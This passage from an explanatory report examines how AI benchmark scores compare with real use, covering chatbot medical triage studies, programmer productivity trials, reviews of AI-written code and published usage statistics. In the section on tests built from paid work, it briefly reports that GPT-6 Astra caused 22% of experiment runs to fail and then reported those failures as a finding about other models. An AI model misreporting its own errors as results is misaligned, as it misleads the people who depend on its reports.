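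### Invented symptoms and old models

None of the participants had the symptoms they were asking about. A person in real pain may describe it better than a participant working from a written scenario, and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But that person may be too frightened to read a long reply carefully, so the trial could either overstate or understate the problem for real patients. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

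The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models were old by the time the paper came out in February 2026. A newer model might ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly, which would reduce both losses. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

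Published trials of newer tools with real users mostly measure something other than whether a chatbot helps someone decide to see a doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA, or not, before seeing a specialist, and compared consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) concerns a chatbot in the Google Health app that helps people prepare questions for an appointment. Both tools are for people who are already going to see a doctor.

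A Chinese trial planned to enrol 6,360 adults and have them use either DeepSeek or a search engine on one of 48 scenarios, according to its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025). Participants answered before and after using the tool, so the researchers could measure whether it changed their answers. The trial finished in July 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published results. The exclusions will matter when interpreting any results, because the rules exclude anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek but only those who took under three with a search engine. This could remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group than from the search group.

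Tests that don't involve users are much more common for newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. On the high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These figures may be good evidence about the models' answers, but the Oxford trial is a reason not to assume that people would understand and follow those answers.

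### Four cases behind a headline about ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the person needs. People can use the product to decide whether to go to hospital, whatever the legal effect of OpenAI's disclaimer.

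The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as lack of insurance made it hard to get care. In each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department immediately.

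Doctors had agreed on a single correct level in half the cases. Of these, ChatGPT Health answered 93.0% correctly when the case called for B and 76.9% when it called for C, but it did worse at the extremes, with 35.2% for A and 48.4% for D, the emergency level. It therefore under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, and this figure made the headlines. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, said that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies.

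That 51.6% is 33 answers out of 64, and the 64 answers come from only four cases. Those four are two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues give the counts:

| Case | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
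| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The 16 variants of each case are also nearly the same question, so the 64 answers give much less information about emergencies in general than answers to 64 different cases would. One of the journal's reviewers made this point about the whole experiment.

After reviewers asked for more detail on emergencies, the researchers also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The researchers ran these cases more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have updated the product in between. Including these answers would have made the headline rate 17% (33 out of 192). That figure is no better as an estimate for real emergencies, because it depends just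 as much on which conditions the researchers chose. The results do suggest that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but was unreliable when the danger lay in how a patient's condition was likely to develop. In one asthma answer, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but added that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

The product's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was also unreliable. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings, and the banner appeared at least once in only four of these 14 cases. In the scenario of a 27-year-old who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 variants with symptoms only, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. This may be the more useful finding for a regulator, because the banner is a safety feature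 that should appear reliably however the model grades the urgency.

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompts were unusual because they told the model to use only the information in the message, give a confidence score and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. When a reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had not tested any other wording, and that a fixed format made the answers easier to compare. They also argued that real users would probably get worse results because they give less complete information. The Oxford trial somewhat supports this argument, but real users can also answer the model's questions, and the prompt stopped the model from asking any.

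### The same advice as a letter and as prose

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to test how much the format matters and got opposing results.

For the first study, the researchers wrote 17 scenarios of their own with the help of AI models. They gave these to five models, both with exam-style rules like those in the ChatGPT Health test and as ordinary patient messages with no rules about the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% with the patient messages. The researchers then took one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. When the models had to give a letter, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in prose, all three recommended emergency care in every run. Two Claude models were right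 every time in both formats.

The second study led the researchers to withdraw the general claim, made in an early version of the paper, that exam formats make models look worse at triage than they are. In this study, they gave six models the original 60 cases, in one variant each. They also had each case rewritten in a patient's voice without changing any facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. The models answered both wordings, sometimes with a letter and sometimes in prose. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the prose answers, including their own, into letters for scoring.

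| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Across all 60 cases, the models scored 78.7% when they answered patient messages in prose, slightly below their 81.8% on the original exam prompt. They scored highest when they answered patient messages with an option letter, so the patient's wording alone did not lower scores. The drop appeared only when patient messages were combined with prose answers, since prose made little difference with the original wording.

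Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why the studies disagree. The studies used different cases, and some patient messages in the first left out measurements, while those in the second kept every fact. The first study also changed several things at once, including the standing instructions to the model. They consider the conversion of prose answers into letters the most important reason. In the first study's asthma case, the models plainly told the patient to get emergency care, so their answers were easy to convert. In the second study, the prose was often conditional. A typical reply to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketone levels now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or there was no way to check. The scoring models were instructed to judge the main recommendation and often recorded this as C. All the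 under-triage in the prose answers to the four emergency cases was of this kind, one level too low.

Researchers disagree about whether such advice is wrong. A doctor on the research team reviewed a sample of 23 difficult answers without seeing the scores and considered 20 safe. The doctor also disagreed with the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard both conditions as emergencies that no experienced clinician would delay treating. One doctor's view of 23 answers cannot settle the disagreement, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their audit does not show that any model's advice is safe.

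The replication also does not explain away the original result. ChatGPT Health chose its letters itself, so nobody misread its prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, and the models they used may well be stronger than the one behind it, which the original study's log recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini. They point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency cases in the variant they used, but this overstates its performance, because its answer to the symptoms-only asthma case in that variant happened to be the only correct one out of 16.

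Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format of a test affects its results. They want testers to have the model answer each case both with a letter and in prose, to report how often the scorers disagree, and to treat cases with and without test results separately. They would also let the model ask questions before it gives a final answer. About 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one reply scores an unfinished conversation. They propose a test with a fixed script, in which the patient's answers to likely questions are written in advance.

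The researchers also acknowledge that, because each format produced a new answer, they cannot fully separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how the scorers read it. The experiment shows that measured safety depends on format, but it does not show that format alone caused the original failures.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Format mattered less in a test of psychiatric advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 112 cases written by AI and checked by a psychiatrist. The cases ranged from depression to psychosis and confusion, with equal numbers at four levels of urgency. For each case, the model received all the relevant facts in one message and chose an urgency level.

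The models under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Because the test included so few distinct emergencies, the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. In the misses, the models often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but gave weight to the absence of an obvious sign, such as current violence or an active intention to die. They reported high confidence in all 23 misses and in almost every other answer, so nobody could have identified the misses from the confidence ratings.

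But 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended more urgent care than the case called for. The models did worst on cases that needed an appointment within a week, getting only 19.6% of them right. Models that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order but set different thresholds between levels. A developer could therefore reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, without making the model better at recognising illness.

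Clinicians disagreed about many of these cases too. Fifty rated the cases independently, and pairs who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time. When the researchers used the clinicians' majority view to decide which cases were clear emergencies, the under-triage rate rose from 5.5% to 8.1%.

The researchers also repeated the test, asking for a one-sentence recommendation instead of using the four-level scale. The models recognised 96.2% of emergencies in this version and 94.4% in the original. The format may have mattered less here because the messages were so complete that the models had little to ask about. Half of the messages were longer than 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write such a message, and some would not realise that they were ill.

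The cases, models and instructions all differed, so these results do not show that models are ten times safer in psychiatry than ChatGPT Health is with asthma. In a separate benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots under-triaged in 10.0% to 22.2% of their answers. OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same cases as ChatGPT Health, according to Weilnhammer and colleagues, so the choice of product also matters. Three members of the psychiatric team work for Microsoft, which sells a consumer health assistant, although its general-purpose Copilot was not among the models tested.

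### What a health regulator could infer

An exam score can help a regulator rule out a model, because a model that fails questions about pneumonia is unlikely to give good advice on pneumonia. A high score does not show that the public will make better decisions with the model, since the Oxford participants had access to models that passed and still did not make better decisions.

The ChatGPT Health test is better at finding faults than at estimating how common they are. A regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain the asthma answers and the missing crisis banners, then run the same prompts after each update to check whether the faults had been fixed. But the regulator could not use the 51.6% figure to predict how many people would be harmed, because that would require a broad sample of emergencies and an estimate of how often each kind occurs in real use.

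The replication shows why a regulator that sets a pass mark should also fix the test format. If a regulator allowed a model to under-triage at most 20% of emergencies, the six models together would pass on the same four cases when given the original prompt and answering with a letter. They would narrowly fail when given a patient's message and answering with a letter, and fail badly when given a patient's message and answering in prose. A company allowed to choose the format could submit results from the one where its model did best. For a product that normally answers in prose, the regulator should probably require prose answers and have several clinicians judge the advice itself, although this is slower than counting letters.

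The psychiatric test lets a regulator compare how cautious different models are, and decide whether fewer missed emergencies are worth more unnecessary visits. The models' overall accuracy of 53% depends on the test having equal numbers of cases at each level of urgency. If 90% of real users had routine problems, 6% needed care within a week, 3% within two days and 1% immediately, the same models would be right only about 45% of the time. A regulator with better information about actual use could correct this estimate.

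Only a trial with users and a control group can show whether a chatbot leaves people better off than a search engine would. This supports the FDA's idea of adding a clinical stage after benchmark tests. Such trials need not be slow or expensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more. A regulator that already had a set of scenarios could repeat the trial whenever a provider made a major change to its model, but it would need larger groups to detect a difference of a few percentage points in how many people choose the right care.

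Even a good trial of this kind uses invented symptoms. Records from real products contain real symptoms, but they don't show whether the advice was correct. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The logs include the symptoms people reported, the care the tool recommended and what they said they intended to do, but not a doctor's diagnosis. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so any difference between the two groups may come from the people rather than the tool. To learn whether someone with chest pain got to hospital in time, a regulator would have to follow up a sample of users, with their consent, and compare the advice with their medical records.

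## Experiments on software and other paid work

Health advice is a hard case because the person asking often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Programmers usually can, because they can read the code the model writes and run it to see whether it works. They also know what to tell the model. If the transfer gap came only from users' ignorance, it should nearly disappear in software.

### Sixteen programmers and a coin flip

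*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their own project for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

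Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomly deciding whether the developer could use AI on it. They then divided the average time per task with AI allowed by the average time with AI forbidden. This design avoided a weakness of earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or finished changes. A developer with AI can produce more of both without getting more done.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Over 246 tasks, it instead increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

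At the time of the trial, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, without help. The results are not directly comparable because the benchmark measures issues completed and the trial measured time. But the benchmark scores would not have led anyone to expect a slowdown.

The result is now out of date, and it was narrow even then. Becker and colleagues studied developers who knew their code extremely well, in projects that averaged over a million lines and had strict standards. They warned against extending the result to other settings or later models. An earlier experiment they cite found a 56% speed-up when programmers used AI to build a very simple web server. The finding about perception may hold for longer. The developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points, because checking that the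 code worked did not tell them how long the job would have taken without AI. Regulators who ask professionals whether a tool helps them should expect similar errors.

### The follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore lacked data on the tasks that would have shown the largest time savings.

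The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to manual work. Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers did other things while an AI agent worked.

For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce, so the evidence that something changed is better than the evidence for a speed-up of any particular size. But the ten who returned may differ from the six who did not, which weakens even that comparison. METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw figures and calls the data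 "only very weak evidence" for its size. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 20% speed-up after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

METR considered several new designs, including shorter experiments with better pay and trials that assign each person to AI or no AI for all their work. It has since tried another of its ideas, a fixed task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing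 to take part. But because the pilot compares two models, it cannot answer the original question of how working with AI compares with working without it, and it covers only one task.

Survey estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the *value* of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as making an attractive dashboard that adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

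### Code that passes the test and fails the review

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model changes the code to fix an issue, and an automatic grader runs tests to check the fix. In practice, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

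Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, and their scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

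Many rejections concerned quality, for example code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions, which can make working software expensive to maintain. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly fix the issue. These changes had still passed the tests, because an automatic score covers only what somebody wrote a test for.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found that the gap seemed to widen over time, but the trend was not significant when it counted only models that were the best at their release.

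Automatic graders can also fail good code. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular fix, so a different and equally valid fix may fail. METR looked for such cases among changes the grader had rejected and found them in only one of 27 issues, which suggests leniency was the larger problem on this benchmark. Other benchmarks may have stricter tests.

Testing an AI model on a benchmark would show faster coding but not the work of reviewing the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise by as much. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

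### Tests built from paid work

Some newer tests use work that people are paid to do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. None of the six met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

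The previous round gives a better idea of how models fall short. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it, so a grader who counted finished tasks instead of criteria would have scored both models at zero. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic although it had many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

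Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it affects the main result. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will always fall short on the remaining tasks.

Three larger tests cover a wider range of jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compared them in February 2026:

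| Test | Where the tasks come from | Average human time | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past projects by freelancers on Upwork | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written by experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

The percentages measure different things. In GDPval, experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the 74% counts ties as well as wins. The Remote Labor Index requires work at least as good as the freelancer's. In APEX-Agents, an AI grades the work against a list of criteria. Its designers also used AI to help make the tasks harder, which may make them less typical of the job.

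These scores are all old for this field. GDPval's leader in February was GPT-5.2 Pro, which is several generations behind today's models. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* gives 4.17% as the top score on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 still held that score, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread in results. Projects in the Remote Labor Index must produce output that a grader can see or hear, so many involve animation, product design or video, where models are weaker than they are with text. GDPval covers occupations with plenty of digital work in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, which leaves out physical work. Experts wrote its tasks, which are mostly research and writing, and each comes with all the necessary information apart from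 what the model can find on the web. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones, which is closer to working in an office.

None of the three lets a model ask the client what they want or revise the work after comments. The testers also remove confidential data and anything that depends on a company's wider plans. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as their scores rise, but they do not think a perfect score would show that a model could take over a whole job.

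*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra led in late November, despite doing poorly in software engineering. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they want to track the work for which the most expensive models are worth the money. That selection is reasonable for investors, but a regulator interested in benefit claims or tenant screening would need nearly the opposite, so GDPx has a large coverage gap in terms of the earlier formula.

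### Which way the tests err

The maintainers' reviews show that a test can overstate how useful a model's work is in practice. Tests built from paid work can understate it. The first models tested on the Remote Labor Index had one hour for projects that took freelancers 29 hours on average, and much of the software they needed was not installed. The testers later fixed much of this, but Photoshop and some design programs still did not run on the system they used. A model that scores low on finishing whole projects can also still be a useful assistant. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, and a model that does a third of an animation well gets no credit for it on the Remote Labor Index.

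Since early 2025, AI's effect on programmers' speed has probably changed from a slowdown to a speedup. METR's trials and some evidence from finished work support this. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI had accepted into the public code of Codex, its coding agent, up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. OpenAI had accepted all of these changes, which partly addresses the objection about rejected code. But AI models estimated the times, and contributors to an AI company's coding agent are not typical programmers.

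METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined work inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and the maintainers' study gives most reason for caution about results on that kind of task.

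The evidence indicates that benchmarks can either overstate or understate real performance, depending on the task, the grader and whether the model gets a second attempt. It doesn't show that they used to overstate performance and now understate it, because a model can speed people up and still do worse in use than its score implies. To show such a change, someone would have to repeat a comparison such as the maintainers' reviews with 2026 models, and METR's comparison stops at 2025.

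Measuring it is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's second trial shows one reason. Once professionals depend on a tool, few will give it up for an experiment, and those who agree are not typical. An agency that wants to know whether AI helps its caseworkers should therefore run the comparison before most of them adopt it.

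## What company records show about use

Since 2025, several companies have published usage statistics, and the shares for the same use differ widely. Programming accounts for about 4% of messages to ChatGPT but more than half of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hundreds of models. Both figures can be right, because they describe different users and one counts messages while the other counts text.

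### From a private message to a percentage

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her chest has felt tight since the morning and asks whether she should wait. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a message would be counted in usage statistics. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. They used only personal accounts and excluded users who gave an age under 18, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or were not logged in. They also excluded banned or deactivated accounts and deleted conversations, so the woman's question would not count if she deleted her chat afterwards. People may well delete sensitive conversations more often than ordinary ones, which would make the figures understate some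 of the uses regulators care about most, but nobody outside the company can check.

An AI tool then removes names and other identifying details. Another model, GPT-5 mini, classifies the message as one of 24 kinds of request, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. It also labels whether the message seems to be part of a job, and whether the user wants information, wants something done, or is only expressing a view. One of OpenAI's examples of a message that isn't work is "does ice reduce pimples?" The researchers see only the labels, and nobody reads the messages.

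This makes the labels hard to check. The researchers could not compare them with a person's reading of the same messages, so they tested the model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. The model's labels correlated highly with human ones. But people who know that strangers may read their messages probably write differently about their marriages and symptoms, so the check is weakest for the most private subjects.

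The last step is to hide small groups. The researchers linked usage to people's occupations through an outside partner, which released no figure covering fewer than 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would be counted in a broader group such as "medical professionals". Signals, the series of regular data releases that OpenAI started in February 2026, puts rare work activities into an "other" category and adds random noise to its counts. Adding noise in this way, a technique called differential privacy, makes it hard to learn anything about a particular message from the published figures.

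Each month of Signals data comes from 100,000 messages, which is enough to measure broad topics well. If 5% of messages concern a subject, sampling error moves the estimate by about 0.14 percentage points either way, before the added noise. But a use that occurs in one in a million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a month's sample.

### What people bring to ChatGPT

By June 2025, people with personal accounts were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 73% of these were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Most of the shift came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT rather than from new users.

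Three broad topics made up 77% of messages: practical guidance (29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%). A request counts as guidance if the answer depends on the person asking, such as a training plan for a particular runner, and as information if it does not, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Tutoring and teaching alone made up 10.2% of messages. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied.

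Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Zao-Sanders had earlier ranked therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, based on material collected by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. The ChatGPT records are much better evidence of proportions, because people post about what they find interesting. Still, about 50 million of the 2.6 billion messages sent each day concerned relationships and personal reflection.

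A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, found the same three topics in the lead and put the number of users at more than a billion. It called multimedia, such as making or analysing images, the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues had put it at just over 7% in mid-2025, so the growth over the year looks modest. At work, people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task as they were outside work.

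Other releases in the series are harder to use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists "health-related documentation" among the fastest-growing tasks at work, but gives no share and does not explain whether this means doctors' notes or insurance forms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This is not strong evidence that uses keep spreading after release, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that can only go up.

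The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It covers only personal plans and leaves out Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Signals does not publish a separate figure for health. OpenAI's classifier has a category that combines health with fitness, beauty and self-care, but the public files merge it into practical guidance. A question about a tight chest is therefore counted in the same group as a request for algebra help or party ideas.

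OpenAI gave a separate figure for health in January 2026. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, and that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. The two figures are consistent, since 5% of 2.5 billion daily messages is 125 million, or about three for each of the 40 million people. They are also consistent with the 2025 study, in which practical guidance other than tutoring and how-to advice made up about 10% of all messages. That 10% covered creative ideas as well as health, fitness, beauty and self-care. But OpenAI counts decoding medical bills and appealing against insurers' refusals as health care, so the 5% does not show how many people ask about urgent symptoms.

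### Claude in chat, in software and at weekends

Anthropic publishes its own series, the Economic Index, which uses a model to match each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. In the January edition, which used data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. API use was more concentrated, with the top ten tasks making up 32%. Computing and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, accounted for about a third of chat and nearly half of API traffic.

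People also handed over more of the work through the API, where Claude usually did the task largely by itself. On Claude.ai, it did so in 45% of conversations, while 52% were collaborative, with the user revising a draft, checking work or learning something. This matters for any rule that relies on human review, because a regulator who looked only at chat records would usually see a person reading each answer and would miss the software that uses answers without anyone reading them.

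Chat use was more varied in the March edition, which covers a week in February 2026. The top ten tasks had fallen to 19% of conversations, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42% and coursework had dropped from 19% to 12% (Anthropic, 2026). School holidays explain some of the drop in coursework, and new users were bringing more casual questions. In the API, the top ten tasks made up 33% of use. Coding was moving there from chat, largely through the agent Claude Code, which splits one job into many small requests that the classifier labels as separate tasks.

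Two kinds of automated API work, sales outreach and trading and market monitoring, had at least doubled their share in three months. The second includes software that proposes specific investments. A financial regulator would want to know about that use and who acts on the proposals, but Anthropic's categories do not show who acts on them.

In the next edition, on spring 2026, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks carried out by an agent. For blog posts, the typical chat had 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human request. An analyst who reads the human side of such a session learns what the person wanted but almost nothing about the choices the agent made.

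Anthropic had also started sampling conversations every hour instead of for one week per report. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned more to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample in February would have missed that rise.

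The weekend figures are shares, so the personal share can rise without any increase in personal conversations. If 35 of every 100 weekday conversations are personal and the other 65 fall to 35 on Saturday, the personal share rises to 50%. The records show that medical questions make up a larger proportion of a provider's traffic at weekends, when many doctors' surgeries are closed, but they do not prove that more people ask such questions then.

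### Copilot and OpenRouter

Microsoft's records suggest that use varies as much by device as by day. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with the Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the leading topic in every hour and every month, and people wanted advice as well as information. GeekWire (2025) reports that work and technical questions dominated business hours on desktop computers, and that Microsoft left out enterprise and school accounts. In a post also titled *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain that Microsoft's system extracts only a summary of each conversation and infers the topic and intent from it.

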